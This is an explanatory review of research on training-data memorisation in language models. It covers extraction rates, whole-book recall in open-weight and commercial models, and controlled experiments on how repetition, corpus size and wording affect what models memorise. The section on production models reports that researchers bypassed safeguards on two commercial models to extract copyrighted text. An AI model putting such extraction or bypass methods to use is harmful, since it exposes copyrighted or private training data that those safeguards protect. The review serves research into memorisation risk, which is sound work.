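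Models can correctly continue some passages they haven't trained on, and this accounts for a much larger share of the measured extraction rate when the test requires fewer tokens. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. With greedy decoding, the model correctly continued 7.54% of the training passages for 10 tokens, compared with an estimated 1.84% of passages outside the training data. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

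The 10-token test gives a rate ten times as high, but a large part of it is not memorisation. The researchers corrected for this by setting a probability threshold that only about 0.1% of passages outside the training data would exceed, then subtracting that 0.1% from the share of training passages above it. After the correction, the 50-token test had the higher rate, at 2.64% compared with 1.06% for the 10-token test. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 as a control for the same purpose, comparing two models instead of two sets of passages. The Wikipedia comparison avoids differences between models, but it depends on how similar the newer entries are to the older ones.

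### With and without the training text

All these tests measure discoverable memorisation, since their prompts come from the training data. Someone without that data would have to obtain the passage from other prompts. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared these two kinds of prompt on passages from the Pile, using several hundred billion tokens of output from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model.

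| | Recovered without the training text | Not recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverable with the true prompt | 1,799 | 3,211 |
| Not discoverable | 618 | 11,019 |

About 36% of the discoverable passages also appeared without the true prompt. Another 618 appeared only without it, so the standard test does not give a strict upper limit on what a model can reproduce. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the test missed these passages because it used greedy decoding. Passages with many copies in the training data were easier to extract with or without the true prompt, so the effect of repetition does not depend on having the training text to use as prompts.

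The measured rate also depends on how much text the model generates. In the first billion tokens, Pythia-1.4B produced about 811,000 different 50-token strings from its training data, while the larger GPT-Neo model produced about 591,000. With far more output, GPT-Neo overtook Pythia, which increasingly repeated strings it had already produced. A test that stopped at a billion tokens would therefore have wrongly suggested that Pythia had memorised more.

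When the training data is private, the measured extraction rate also depends on which texts researchers compare the outputs with. Nasr and colleagues assembled nine terabytes of public text as a substitute for OpenAI's training data. Of 494 ChatGPT outputs they checked by hand, 70 matched this collection, but 150 matched something on the web.

The standard test can miss memorised text in a model trained to act as a chatbot. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced and prompted it with all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them exactly, while a related OpenAI model without the conversational training completed 75%. A chatbot's low rate may therefore show only that it does not continue text on request.

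A model's general ability may be a poor guide to how much training text it emits, but the evidence is thin. Nasr and colleagues describe Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B as comparably accurate, yet Mistral produced 13 times as many different strings found in the nine-terabyte collection. The collection included part of Falcon's training data, so missing sources are unlikely to explain Falcon's low count. However, they also call Mistral the most accurate model of its size in their study, and they conclude that larger and more capable models are generally more vulnerable to extraction. The OPT models, which had relatively little training, did poorly on benchmarks and also emitted little training text.

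### Whole books in open-weight models

An average over a corpus can hide works that a model has memorised almost completely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

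For each book, they computed *q* for overlapping 50-token passages, using the 50 tokens before each passage as the prompt. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that are in at least one passage whose *q* reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book.

| Model | *q* at least 1% | *q* at least 10% | *q* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
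| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1's coverage is 3.6 times Llama 1's at the lowest of these thresholds and almost ten times at the highest. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the ranking of the models depends on the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B has slightly higher coverage than Pythia-12B at 1%, but Pythia's coverage is more than twice Llama's at 50%. Both figures are below 0.4%, so the reversal involves very little text.

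Longer prompts also changed the results for some books. At a threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Most of the 200 books showed little memorisation in most models with 50-token prompts.

At the main threshold of 0.1%, the method appears to count very few guesses as extraction. When the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the training cutoff, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In one of those books, a novel, no other passage had a *q* above about 10^−15.

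Ordinary text scores so low that a passage can show clear signs of memorisation even if no one could obtain it by sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared books in Llama's training data with newer books by the same authors. After removing quotations of older works from each newer book, they set the threshold just above the highest *q* in the remaining text. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book lay in passages with a 95% chance of being reproduced exactly in 100,000 samples. A user drawing a thousand samples a second would need several times the age of the universe to obtain a passage with the lowest qualifying probability.

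Allowing up to five token edits per passage raised the share obtainable within 100,000 samples to at least 18.7%. The researchers calculated this lower bound with the technique from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). The result for the same model and book is therefore 12%, 19% or 69%, depending on whether one counts exact copies, close copies or any detectable trace of memorisation.

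### Whole books in production models

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of a book that four commercial models reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. In tests run in August and September 2025, the share of the first *Harry Potter* book reproduced was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1.

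Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and make no general comparison of risk, so these figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorised. The researchers had to bypass safeguards to get the results for Claude and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% is a poor measure of how much of the book it could have produced without the refusal.

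The figure for Claude is close to the 96.3% coverage that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 70B at the 0.1% threshold, but the tests differ greatly. To measure coverage, the tester supplies true text from throughout the book and combines many separate 50-token successes, whereas Claude generated the book from its opening. In a test closer to Claude's, Llama started from the first few words and generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

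*Harry Potter* was an extreme case for the commercial models too. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books, choosing mainly titles that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of the text. They extracted almost all of two copyrighted books and two public-domain books from Claude.

### Do copies explain the differences between books?

The books that models memorise most are often famous ones, which probably have more copies and quotations online. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues expected this and deliberately included popular titles in their sample. The best evidence comes from individual passages, such as the two parts of *Beloved* that all seven of the largest models in their main comparison reproduced. These parts contain famous quotations that the researchers found in many places online. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole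 copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied quotations from one book in the collection, including verses from the King James Bible.

Quotations can explain isolated memorised passages but not the recall of an entire novel, most of which nobody quotes. Recalling a whole novel would require copies of the full text, repeated passes through the same copy, or a training method that needs few exposures. A book's fame doesn't fully explain recall either, because models differ on the same book. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. These models are similar in size, so the difference probably comes from their training data or methods.

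Outsiders do not know how many copies of each book were in the training data for Llama and the commercial models, or how often the developers repeated them, so they cannot test whether the differences between books follow the log-linear trend. Researchers could count the copies in Pythia's public training data, but there is almost no difference between books for those counts to predict. At the 1% threshold, Pythia-12B's coverage was 0.40% for *Harry Potter* and 0.34% for *Sandman Slim*.

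## What happens when researchers set the number of exposures themselves?

Repetition still increases memorisation when researchers choose at random which passages to repeat, so the correlation in natural data is at least partly causal. The experiments also show that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus, and that the effect fades if the model stops seeing copies early in training. Some facts remain almost entirely unlearned until their frequency or the model's size passes a threshold.

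### Why natural counts can mislead

In a natural corpus, text with many copies, such as licences and website templates, is often easy to continue. Suppose a model can complete 80% of templates and 5% of ordinary prose, however often each passage appears. If templates make up 10% of the passages with one copy and 90% of those with 100 copies, the model will complete 12.5% of the first group and 72.5% of the second. Plotting completion rate against number of copies would suggest that repetition has a strong effect, although in this example it has none.

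Researchers can remove the problem by randomly choosing which passages appear once and which appear 100 times, so that both groups contain about the same mix of templates and prose. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the number of copies. Passages assigned zero copies show how well the model does on similar text it hasn't trained on. In their retraining experiment, Kandpal and colleagues compared including all of a fact's documents with including none, so they could not measure how recall changes between those two points.

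In several experiments on verbatim extraction, researchers set the number of copies themselves. Xu and colleagues inserted 500 book passages at each of several frequencies, and the *Apertus* team used the same method in a full-scale training run. von Arx and Dieudonné used 2,810 excerpts at each of 12 frequencies. They first scored candidate excerpts with a model trained only on web text and discarded any that this model already seemed to have memorised.

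### The design of Hubble

*Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole, Khan and colleagues, applies random assignment to many kinds of text at once. Its core experiment has eight models, one for each combination of model size (1 or 8 billion parameters), corpus size (100 or 500 billion tokens) and corpus version. The "standard" models trained on filtered web text, and the "perturbed" models on the same text with insertions.

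The insertions included 1,000-character passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. The researchers randomly assigned most items to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. For every item with 256 copies, about ten had one copy and 28 had none.

They also made sure the assigned count was close to the true count. They removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the longer items and dropped short benchmark questions that already appeared in the corpus. They placed each copy between two existing documents and never split it across training sequences. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. The insertions did not lower the models' scores on general benchmarks.

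With so many insertions in one run, one kind of text might have affected how well the model memorised another. To check, the researchers trained three more 1-billion-parameter models, one with only the copyright material, one with only the privacy material and one with only the benchmark material. The results matched those of the model trained on all three kinds.

Random assignment failed for one benchmark, ELLie, which tests whether a model understands sentences with omitted words. The perturbed models scored above 50% even on questions with zero copies, while the standard models scored near zero. Many of the questions share their opening sentence, so a question with zero copies could have a near-duplicate with 16 copies. The researchers therefore excluded ELLie from their analysis of corpus size.

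### How much each increase in copies adds

The most detailed published figures measure how well a model's loss can be used to distinguish items it trained on from items it didn't. Loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a text, so familiar text has a lower loss. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted item has a lower loss than a randomly chosen item with no copies in the training data. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. All the models in the table trained on 500 billion tokens, and the passages come from little-read books.

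| Copies | Passages, 1B model | Passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model, about seven times the size of the smaller one, scored about the same with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64, on both passages and biographies.

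The effect of a single copy is too small to distinguish from chance here. The standard 8-billion-parameter model should score 0.5 on every group, because it trained on none of the items, but its scores on passages and biographies ranged from 0.49 to 0.55. A single copy did have a detectable effect in other tests, where perturbed models trained on 100 billion tokens answered more questions correctly on three benchmarks, including PopQA, when the question and its answer had appeared once in the training data.

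Language models need more copies of a passage to reproduce it exactly than to predict it more accurately. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after 4 copies. Exact reproduction rose only at 16 copies, in a test that gave the model 50 tokens and required the next 100. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing detail almost every time, as long as the prompt contained most of the rest.

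Models do not learn every detail of a document equally well from the same number of copies. With highly repeated biographies, the models could reproduce email addresses from little context. But given only the person's name and nationality, they chose the right occupation from a list less than half the time, although they chose most other details almost perfectly.

*Hubble* also separates the effect of copies from the effect of fame by comparing passages from Project Gutenberg books downloaded over 5,000 times with passages from books downloaded fewer than 100 times. At the same number of copies, the 1-billion-parameter model memorised both about equally well, and the 8-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the popular books. This fits the idea that models recite famous books mainly because their training data contain more copies of the text. However, the comparison leaves out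 much of fame's usual effect, because the researchers had removed web documents that overlapped heavily with the passages.

Models with similar parameter counts can also memorise different amounts. Among three models with about 1.2 billion parameters, the 32-layer model memorised slightly more than the 16-layer model, and the 8-layer model memorised the least.

### Does the count matter, or the count relative to the corpus?

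When a text appeared the same number of times in training, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than the one trained on 100 billion, on nearly every task. The researchers call this dilution and conclude that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus.

For a passage with 64 copies, spread evenly through training, the two runs compare as follows.

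| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 64 | 64 |
| Copies per billion tokens | 0.64 | 0.128 |
| Updates to the model during training | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Average updates between copies | 750 | about 3,700 |
| Copies needed for 0.64 per billion tokens | 64 | 320 |

If memorisation depended only on the raw count, it would be equal in the two runs. If it depended only on relative frequency, 64 copies in the larger corpus would have the same effect as about 13 in the smaller one, and the passage would need 320 copies in the larger corpus to be memorised equally well.

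Studies of a single corpus cannot tell these possibilities apart. Let *n* be the count and *N* the size of the corpus. A log-linear law in relative frequency is

accuracy = *a* + *b* log₁₀(*n*/*N*) = (*a* − *b* log₁₀ *N*) + *b* log₁₀ *n*

Within one corpus, *N* is constant, so the part in brackets is just another intercept, and the slope and R² are the same whether researchers use counts or relative frequencies. The intercept changes between corpora. With a slope of ten points per tenfold increase, accuracy at a given count would be seven points lower in a corpus five times as large.

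A developer who trains on five times as much text of the same kind should expect a gain of about seven points if raw counts determine the result, but no gain if relative frequency does, because the extra text would dilute the added exposures.

*Hubble* establishes that dilution occurs, but comparing two corpus sizes does not show that it takes exactly five times as many copies to offset a corpus five times as large, and fewer may be enough. A direct test would insert 320 copies of some passages into the larger corpus and compare them with passages that have 64 copies in the smaller one.

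### When the copies stop

The timing of the copies also matters. *Hubble* trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. When all the copies appeared in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they all appeared in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model trained with copies spread throughout the run. Tests every 2,000 updates showed memorisation rising until the insertions ended, then declining.

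Confining the copies to a quarter of the run also brings them closer together, so a passage with 256 copies appears every 47 updates on average instead of every 188. This closer spacing could explain part of the last-quarter model's advantage over the model with spread-out copies. It cannot explain the difference between the first and last quarters, because the spacing was the same in both. Smaller updates cannot explain that difference either. The learning rate, which scales each update, had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by the last quarter, yet the model retained more from the late copies.

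Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had already measured this gain and decay update by update. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on the original data, adding passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 updates apart. Training then continued for another 1,500 updates without the passages.

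After each update, the researchers measured the log-probability of a short phrase that completes a sentence from the passage. It rose sharply when the passage appeared and peaked within a few updates, because the optimiser carries part of each adjustment into the next ones. It then fell until the passage appeared again. If the passage reappeared before the earlier gain had completely faded, the new gain added to what remained.

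To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated the share of the total gain that remained after *t* updates:

R(*t*) = (log-probability after *t* updates − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the last peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

They call the decline a power law, but the formula they fitted is a straight line in the logarithm of time:

R(*t*₂) − R(*t*₁) = −*a* log(*t*₂/*t*₁)

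Under this formula, each tenfold increase in time lowers R by the same amount, so R reaches zero at a definite time, whereas under a power law R would fall by the same percentage each time and never reach zero. The fits had an R² above 0.80 for the original sentences. For the 7-billion-parameter model at its middle checkpoint, *a* was 0.25 for sentences from repeated passages, and the line reached zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. The logarithms must be to base 10, since natural logarithms would put the loss within a single update. On this line, three quarters of the gain remains after 25 updates, half after 250, a quarter after 2,500 and none after 25,000.

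Estimates of when the gain disappears completely are long extrapolations, because the measurements stopped at about 1,500 updates, when roughly 30% of the gain remained. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimates range from about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint and the test.

Chang and colleagues propose that a model cannot learn a fact whose exposures are further apart than a certain limit, no matter how long it trains. If the limit is 105 billion tokens, a fact in a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens needs at least 14 evenly spaced exposures for the gains from each one to accumulate. The fact therefore needs a minimum frequency relative to the size of the corpus, which makes forgetting one possible explanation for dilution. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers measured log-probabilities and did not check when the model started giving correct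 answers.

The later *Hubble* results fit this account. When copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model then trained on 75 billion tokens without them. Chang and colleagues estimated that OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model would completely lose sentences memorised from exact copies after 40 billion tokens for the middle checkpoint and 60 billion for the late one. The agreement is only rough because the two experiments used different data and training settings.

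Forgetting also depends on the batch size, the number of sequences the model processes before each update. When Chang and colleagues cut it from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the effect was estimated to disappear completely after about 3 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. They also reset the optimiser for this test, which may have contributed. Laws fitted to counts and model size do not include the batch size.

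### Facts that a model learns suddenly

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a small change in the relative frequency of a set of facts can determine whether a model learns almost none of them or most of them. They mixed biographies of invented people with web text and varied the share of biographies in the training data. Each biography gave five details, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the wording changed with each exposure. They counted a detail as learned if the model, under greedy decoding, exactly completed a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

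A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies mixed in, scored near zero when biographies made up 25% of the data or less. Its accuracy rose steadily once their share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, scored near zero when the share was 30% and about 80% when it was 40%. When the researchers fixed the share and varied the model's size, accuracy again stayed near zero until the model reached a certain size, then climbed quickly past 60%. They call these jumps phase transitions and found similar ones in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

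Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after about 3,000 exposures to each person, as did the 410-million-parameter model after about 200. (The paper reverses these two counts, but its dataset sizes and training lengths imply this order.) At a share of 40%, the larger model reached 80% after only about 100 exposures. The larger model therefore recalled almost nothing with twice as many exposures at half the relative frequency, which the number of exposures alone cannot explain.

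The paper's figures also imply how often each person had to appear in the training data before a model began to learn about them. The 70-million-parameter model needed about one exposure every 110 million tokens. The 410-million-parameter model needed between one exposure every 430 million tokens and one every 320 million. The larger model, about six times the size, therefore needed a quarter to a third of the frequency, which is close to the ratio in the *Hubble* table.

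Gu and colleagues attribute the jumps to how a model divides its limited capacity between kinds of text. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the items worth most per unit of weight, where worth is the reduction in the model's average loss. Learning web text reduces the loss a lot at first, through common words and grammar, and less later. The biographies are independent of one another, so each unit of capacity used for them reduces the loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all. That amount is proportional to the biographies' share of the data.

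As an invented example, suppose that the next million bits spent on web text reduce the loss by 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of millions already spent on it. A million bits spent on biographies reduce it by *r*, the biographies' share. Web text is the better use of capacity until 1/*c* falls to *r*, that is, for the first 1/*r* million bits. The best division is then:

| Model's capacity | Spent on biographies at a 10% share | Spent on biographies at a 20% share |
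|---|---|---|
| 4 million bits | 0 | 0 |
| 8 million bits | 0 | 3 million |
| 12 million bits | 2 million | 7 million |

A slight increase in model size or in the biographies' share of the training data can thus take a model from learning nothing about the people to learning a substantial amount. The theory also predicts that the threshold share falls as a power of model size, which the researchers confirmed with invented biographies and with facts from Wikipedia. It suggests training on a random subset of the biographies while keeping their overall share the same, so that each person appears more often. Models trained this way memorised significantly more people in total, although they had fewer to learn from.

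The theory assumes an ideally trained model and does not include forgetting, so it competes with Chang and colleagues' explanation of why rare facts go unlearned. If rapid forgetting caused the thresholds, smaller batches should make learning harder. Gu and colleagues found similar trends with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, with slightly higher accuracy for smaller batches at large shares. This weakly favours limited capacity as the explanation, since the batch sizes covered only a fourfold range.

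As with verbatim extraction, single items can change abruptly even when the average rises log-linearly, because natural facts can have different thresholds. The biographies in a set all have the same format and frequency, so they reach their thresholds together. If the thresholds of natural facts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 documents, each tenfold increase in documents takes another third of the facts past their thresholds, and average accuracy rises in a straight line on that scale.

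The smooth average can therefore mislead anyone who uses a small model to forecast a larger one's knowledge of a narrow subject. A small model that scores zero on a set of similar facts could be just below the threshold or far below it. Gu and colleagues warn developers who test training data on small models about this problem. The shares of 10 to 40% in their experiments are much higher than usual (Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training data), so it is unclear how sharp the jumps are in ordinary training.

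### How many facts fit in a model?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies alone and calculated how many bits of information the models must have stored to answer as accurately as they did. Choosing one of *D* equally likely values takes log₂ *D* bits, so a birthplace drawn from 200 cities carries 7.6 bits and a birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries 16.0. The university, subject, employer and pronoun bring the total to about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

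After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of roughly four million people. After 100 exposures, the models stored about half as much, 1 bit per parameter. As in Gu and colleagues' experiments, exposures to the same fact were usually worded differently.

At 1,000 exposures, the amount a model stored hardly depended on its design. At 100, GPT-2's design stored 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts and the same total number of parameters, though the mixture-of-experts model used 8.8% of its parameters for each token. That agrees with Smith and colleagues' results for references.

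Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They extrapolate the model's capacity, 14 billion bits, from their experiments, but their figure for the amount of knowledge in Wikipedia and the textbooks is a rough estimate from word counts. A model also reaches this capacity only if it is trained on every fact about 1,000 times, and most facts in natural text are rare.

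Other text in the training data reduces capacity much further. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of "junk" for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. The last column of the table is calculated from their published reductions, which are all relative to capacity after 100 exposures without junk.

| Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter, useful facts only | Bits per parameter, with junk |
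|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 300 | | 0.33 |
| 600 | | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

Models trained with junk data stored less after 1,000 exposures than models trained without it did after 100. With junk, capacity rose almost sevenfold when exposures tripled from 100 to 300, but only about 15% from 600 to 1,000. A threshold would produce this steep rise and leveling off.

The researchers largely restored the lost capacity by putting the same special token before every useful passage. This shrank the reduction at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Naming the source website at the start of a document should have a similar effect. The exposures, model size and corpus were otherwise unchanged, so a law based only on these would not have predicted the tenfold difference in what the model stored.

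### Larger models need fewer exposures

Larger models need fewer exposures to memorise the same passage, and capacity alone does not explain why. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on random strings of 100 zeros and ones, which contain no patterns to learn. This ruled out the explanation that larger models are better at predicting language and so have less to learn from each passage.

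They generated 100,000 strings and showed them to the model with Zipfian frequencies, proportional to 1/*k* at rank *k*. They counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its digits correctly. The number of memorised strings grew in proportion to model size, which they converted to a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. This conversion counts all 100 bits of each memorised string. Storing a string with 90% of its digits correct, and no record of which ones are correct, takes only about 53 bits, so the true capacity could be lower.

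Rarer strings needed fewer presentations to be memorised. In models with 12 layers, the number fell in proportion to *k*^(−0.7), so a string ten times as rare needed about a fifth as many. It still took about twice as long to memorise, because it appeared a tenth as often. By then the model had already memorised many common strings and seemed to store new ones more efficiently, which Nguyen and colleagues call meta-memorisation.

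They derive their law for the speed of memorisation by first assuming that the amount a model stores per presentation grows with training time as *t*^β.

1. By time *t*, the total stored for the string at rank *k* is proportional to (1/*k*) · *t*^(β + 1), because the string appears in a share 1/*k* of the presentations.
2. The model has memorised the string when this total reaches 100 bits, so *t* must be proportional to *k*^(1/(β + 1)).
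3. The measured time is the number of presentations needed divided by their frequency, *k*^(−0.7)/*k*^(−1), or *k*^0.3. Setting 1/(β + 1) equal to 0.3 gives β = 2.3.

For models with a single layer, the measured exponent was 0.85 instead of 0.7, which gives a β of about 5.7. A small error in an exponent this close to 1 greatly changes β. Within each design, models of every size followed nearly the same law, but larger models' efficiency kept improving for longer, so they needed fewer presentations for the rarest strings.

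To test the effect directly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest single-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after one presentation, but most took more. By the end of training, the model had largely forgotten the original strings, as happened with the early insertions in *Hubble*.

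Chang and colleagues found no such improvement in language models. Each exposure had a larger immediate effect on the 7-billion-parameter model than on the 1-billion-parameter one, but the effect was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. The two results may describe different stages of training, because Nguyen and colleagues followed their models from the start, whereas Chang and colleagues took their first measurement after about 170 billion tokens, when any early improvement could have already finished. The random strings also gave Nguyen and colleagues' models nothing to learn except how to memorise, which may have made the improvement much larger than it would be in language.

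## Does repeating a passage teach the fact it states?

Repeating a passage teaches a model to recite it, but not necessarily to answer questions about it. In one controlled experiment, a model that had memorised biographies in a single wording correctly answered about 10% of questions about the people in them. A model trained on five wordings of each biography, with the sentences in varying order, correctly answered 97%. Factual recall and verbatim extraction therefore follow different laws, although the counts that predict them are often both high for well-known facts in natural text.

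### The same fact in 100 copies or 100 wordings

Suppose that two corpora each contain 100 documents that state where Tova Lindqvar was born. In the first, all 100 documents contain the same passage, word for word. In the second, the wording differs in every document.

| | 100 identical copies | 100 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention both names | 100 | 100 |
| Copies of any one passage | 100 | 1 |
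| Accuracy on the question, by BLOOM-176B's trend | 35% | 35% |
| Chance that the model can recite a given passage | High | Low |

The recall law predicts the same accuracy for both corpora, because a co-occurrence count includes every document equally. The extraction law predicts that the model will often recite the passage repeated in the first corpus, but rarely any of the varied passages in the second. If copies of one passage teach the fact less well than varied wordings do, the recall law's prediction is too high for the first corpus or too low for the second. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents in natural text, which contains both copies and rewordings, so their slope reflects the average mix of the two.

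### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

In September 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li compared training on one wording of a fact with training on several. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. They then trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies alone, for about 540 passes.

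A model trained this way has never seen a question, so the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half the people, then asked it about the other half. It could answer these questions only by using what it had learned from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text of the biography. It also learned the answers to the fine-tuning questions almost perfectly. On questions about the other half of the people, it averaged 9.7%. Changing the biographies changed this figure greatly:

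| Biographies of each person in the training data | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

These models all had the same architecture and training settings, so longer training is unlikely to explain the gains. More repetition did not help either. A 682-million-parameter model also failed after 1,350 exposures to each biography. It had about 6,800 parameters per person, and 30 would have been enough to store each person's facts at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li later measured.

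Sentence order affects what the model can use to predict each detail. If the employer always follows the birth date, birthplace, university and subject, the model can learn to predict the employer from all of that text, but a question supplies only the name. In the standard order, the birth date always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of birth date questions correctly but did poorly on the other details. Some of its other correct answers may have been guesses, since "New York" is the right city for 13.7% of employers.

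Measurements of the models' activations support this explanation. When the training data had one biography per person, a simple classifier could identify the employer only after the model had processed the text up to the word just before the employer's name. With five shuffled wordings per person, the classifier could identify it before the model had processed any of the details.

### Varied text about other people

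A model can learn to answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one wording if it also trains on varied text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people to the training data, each with five shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model on questions about this group. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

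Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of the second group did not have this effect, so the extra text apparently has to present similar facts in a similar form. The web contains many varied biographies of famous people, so a model trained on it may be able to use a fact about an obscure person even if that fact appears in only one wording. The number of wordings therefore doesn't fully predict whether a model can use a fact, either.

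Questions can have a similar effect if they appear early enough. When the original training included questions about half the people, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. However, questions and answers made up four fifths of the entries in this mixture, far more than in an ordinary pretraining corpus.

Allen-Zhu and Li report that their original finding held in later tests with up to a billion parameters and 20 million people, and that another group confirmed it in the pretrained Llama-7B. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, partly dispute it. They had eight language models memorise pairs of subjects and objects linked by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them on a small set of meaningful prompts. The models learned to use the memorised facts with the new prompts.

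The two results may be compatible. Wu and colleagues had models associate the subject directly with the object, without five other details that could serve as cues. The birth date is in a similar position in the biographies, and it is also the detail on which Allen-Zhu and Li had their best results with a single wording. Wu and colleagues' experiments show that rote repetition can produce usable knowledge, so training on identical copies does not always lead to a low score.

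### Paraphrases in an ordinary corpus

*Hubble* compares copies with paraphrases in a corpus of mostly web text. It trained additional models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, replacing the repeated biographies with paraphrases. For a biography with 64 copies in the main experiment, for example, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 64 versions. Software checked that every version contained all the details.

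Whether exact copies or paraphrases worked better as training text depended on how much of the biography the prompt contained. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter models saw a biography with one detail missing and chose that detail from a list. The model trained on exact copies was right 100% of the time, and the model trained on paraphrases 89%. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase-trained model did better on highly repeated biographies.

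The name-only prompts, such as "Dora Sloan is an alumni of", closely match sentences in the original biographies. This should have favoured the model trained on exact copies, so its lower score is good evidence that varied wording makes facts easier to recall from a name. The advantage did not extend to every test, as the researchers could not get the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases to write the details itself.

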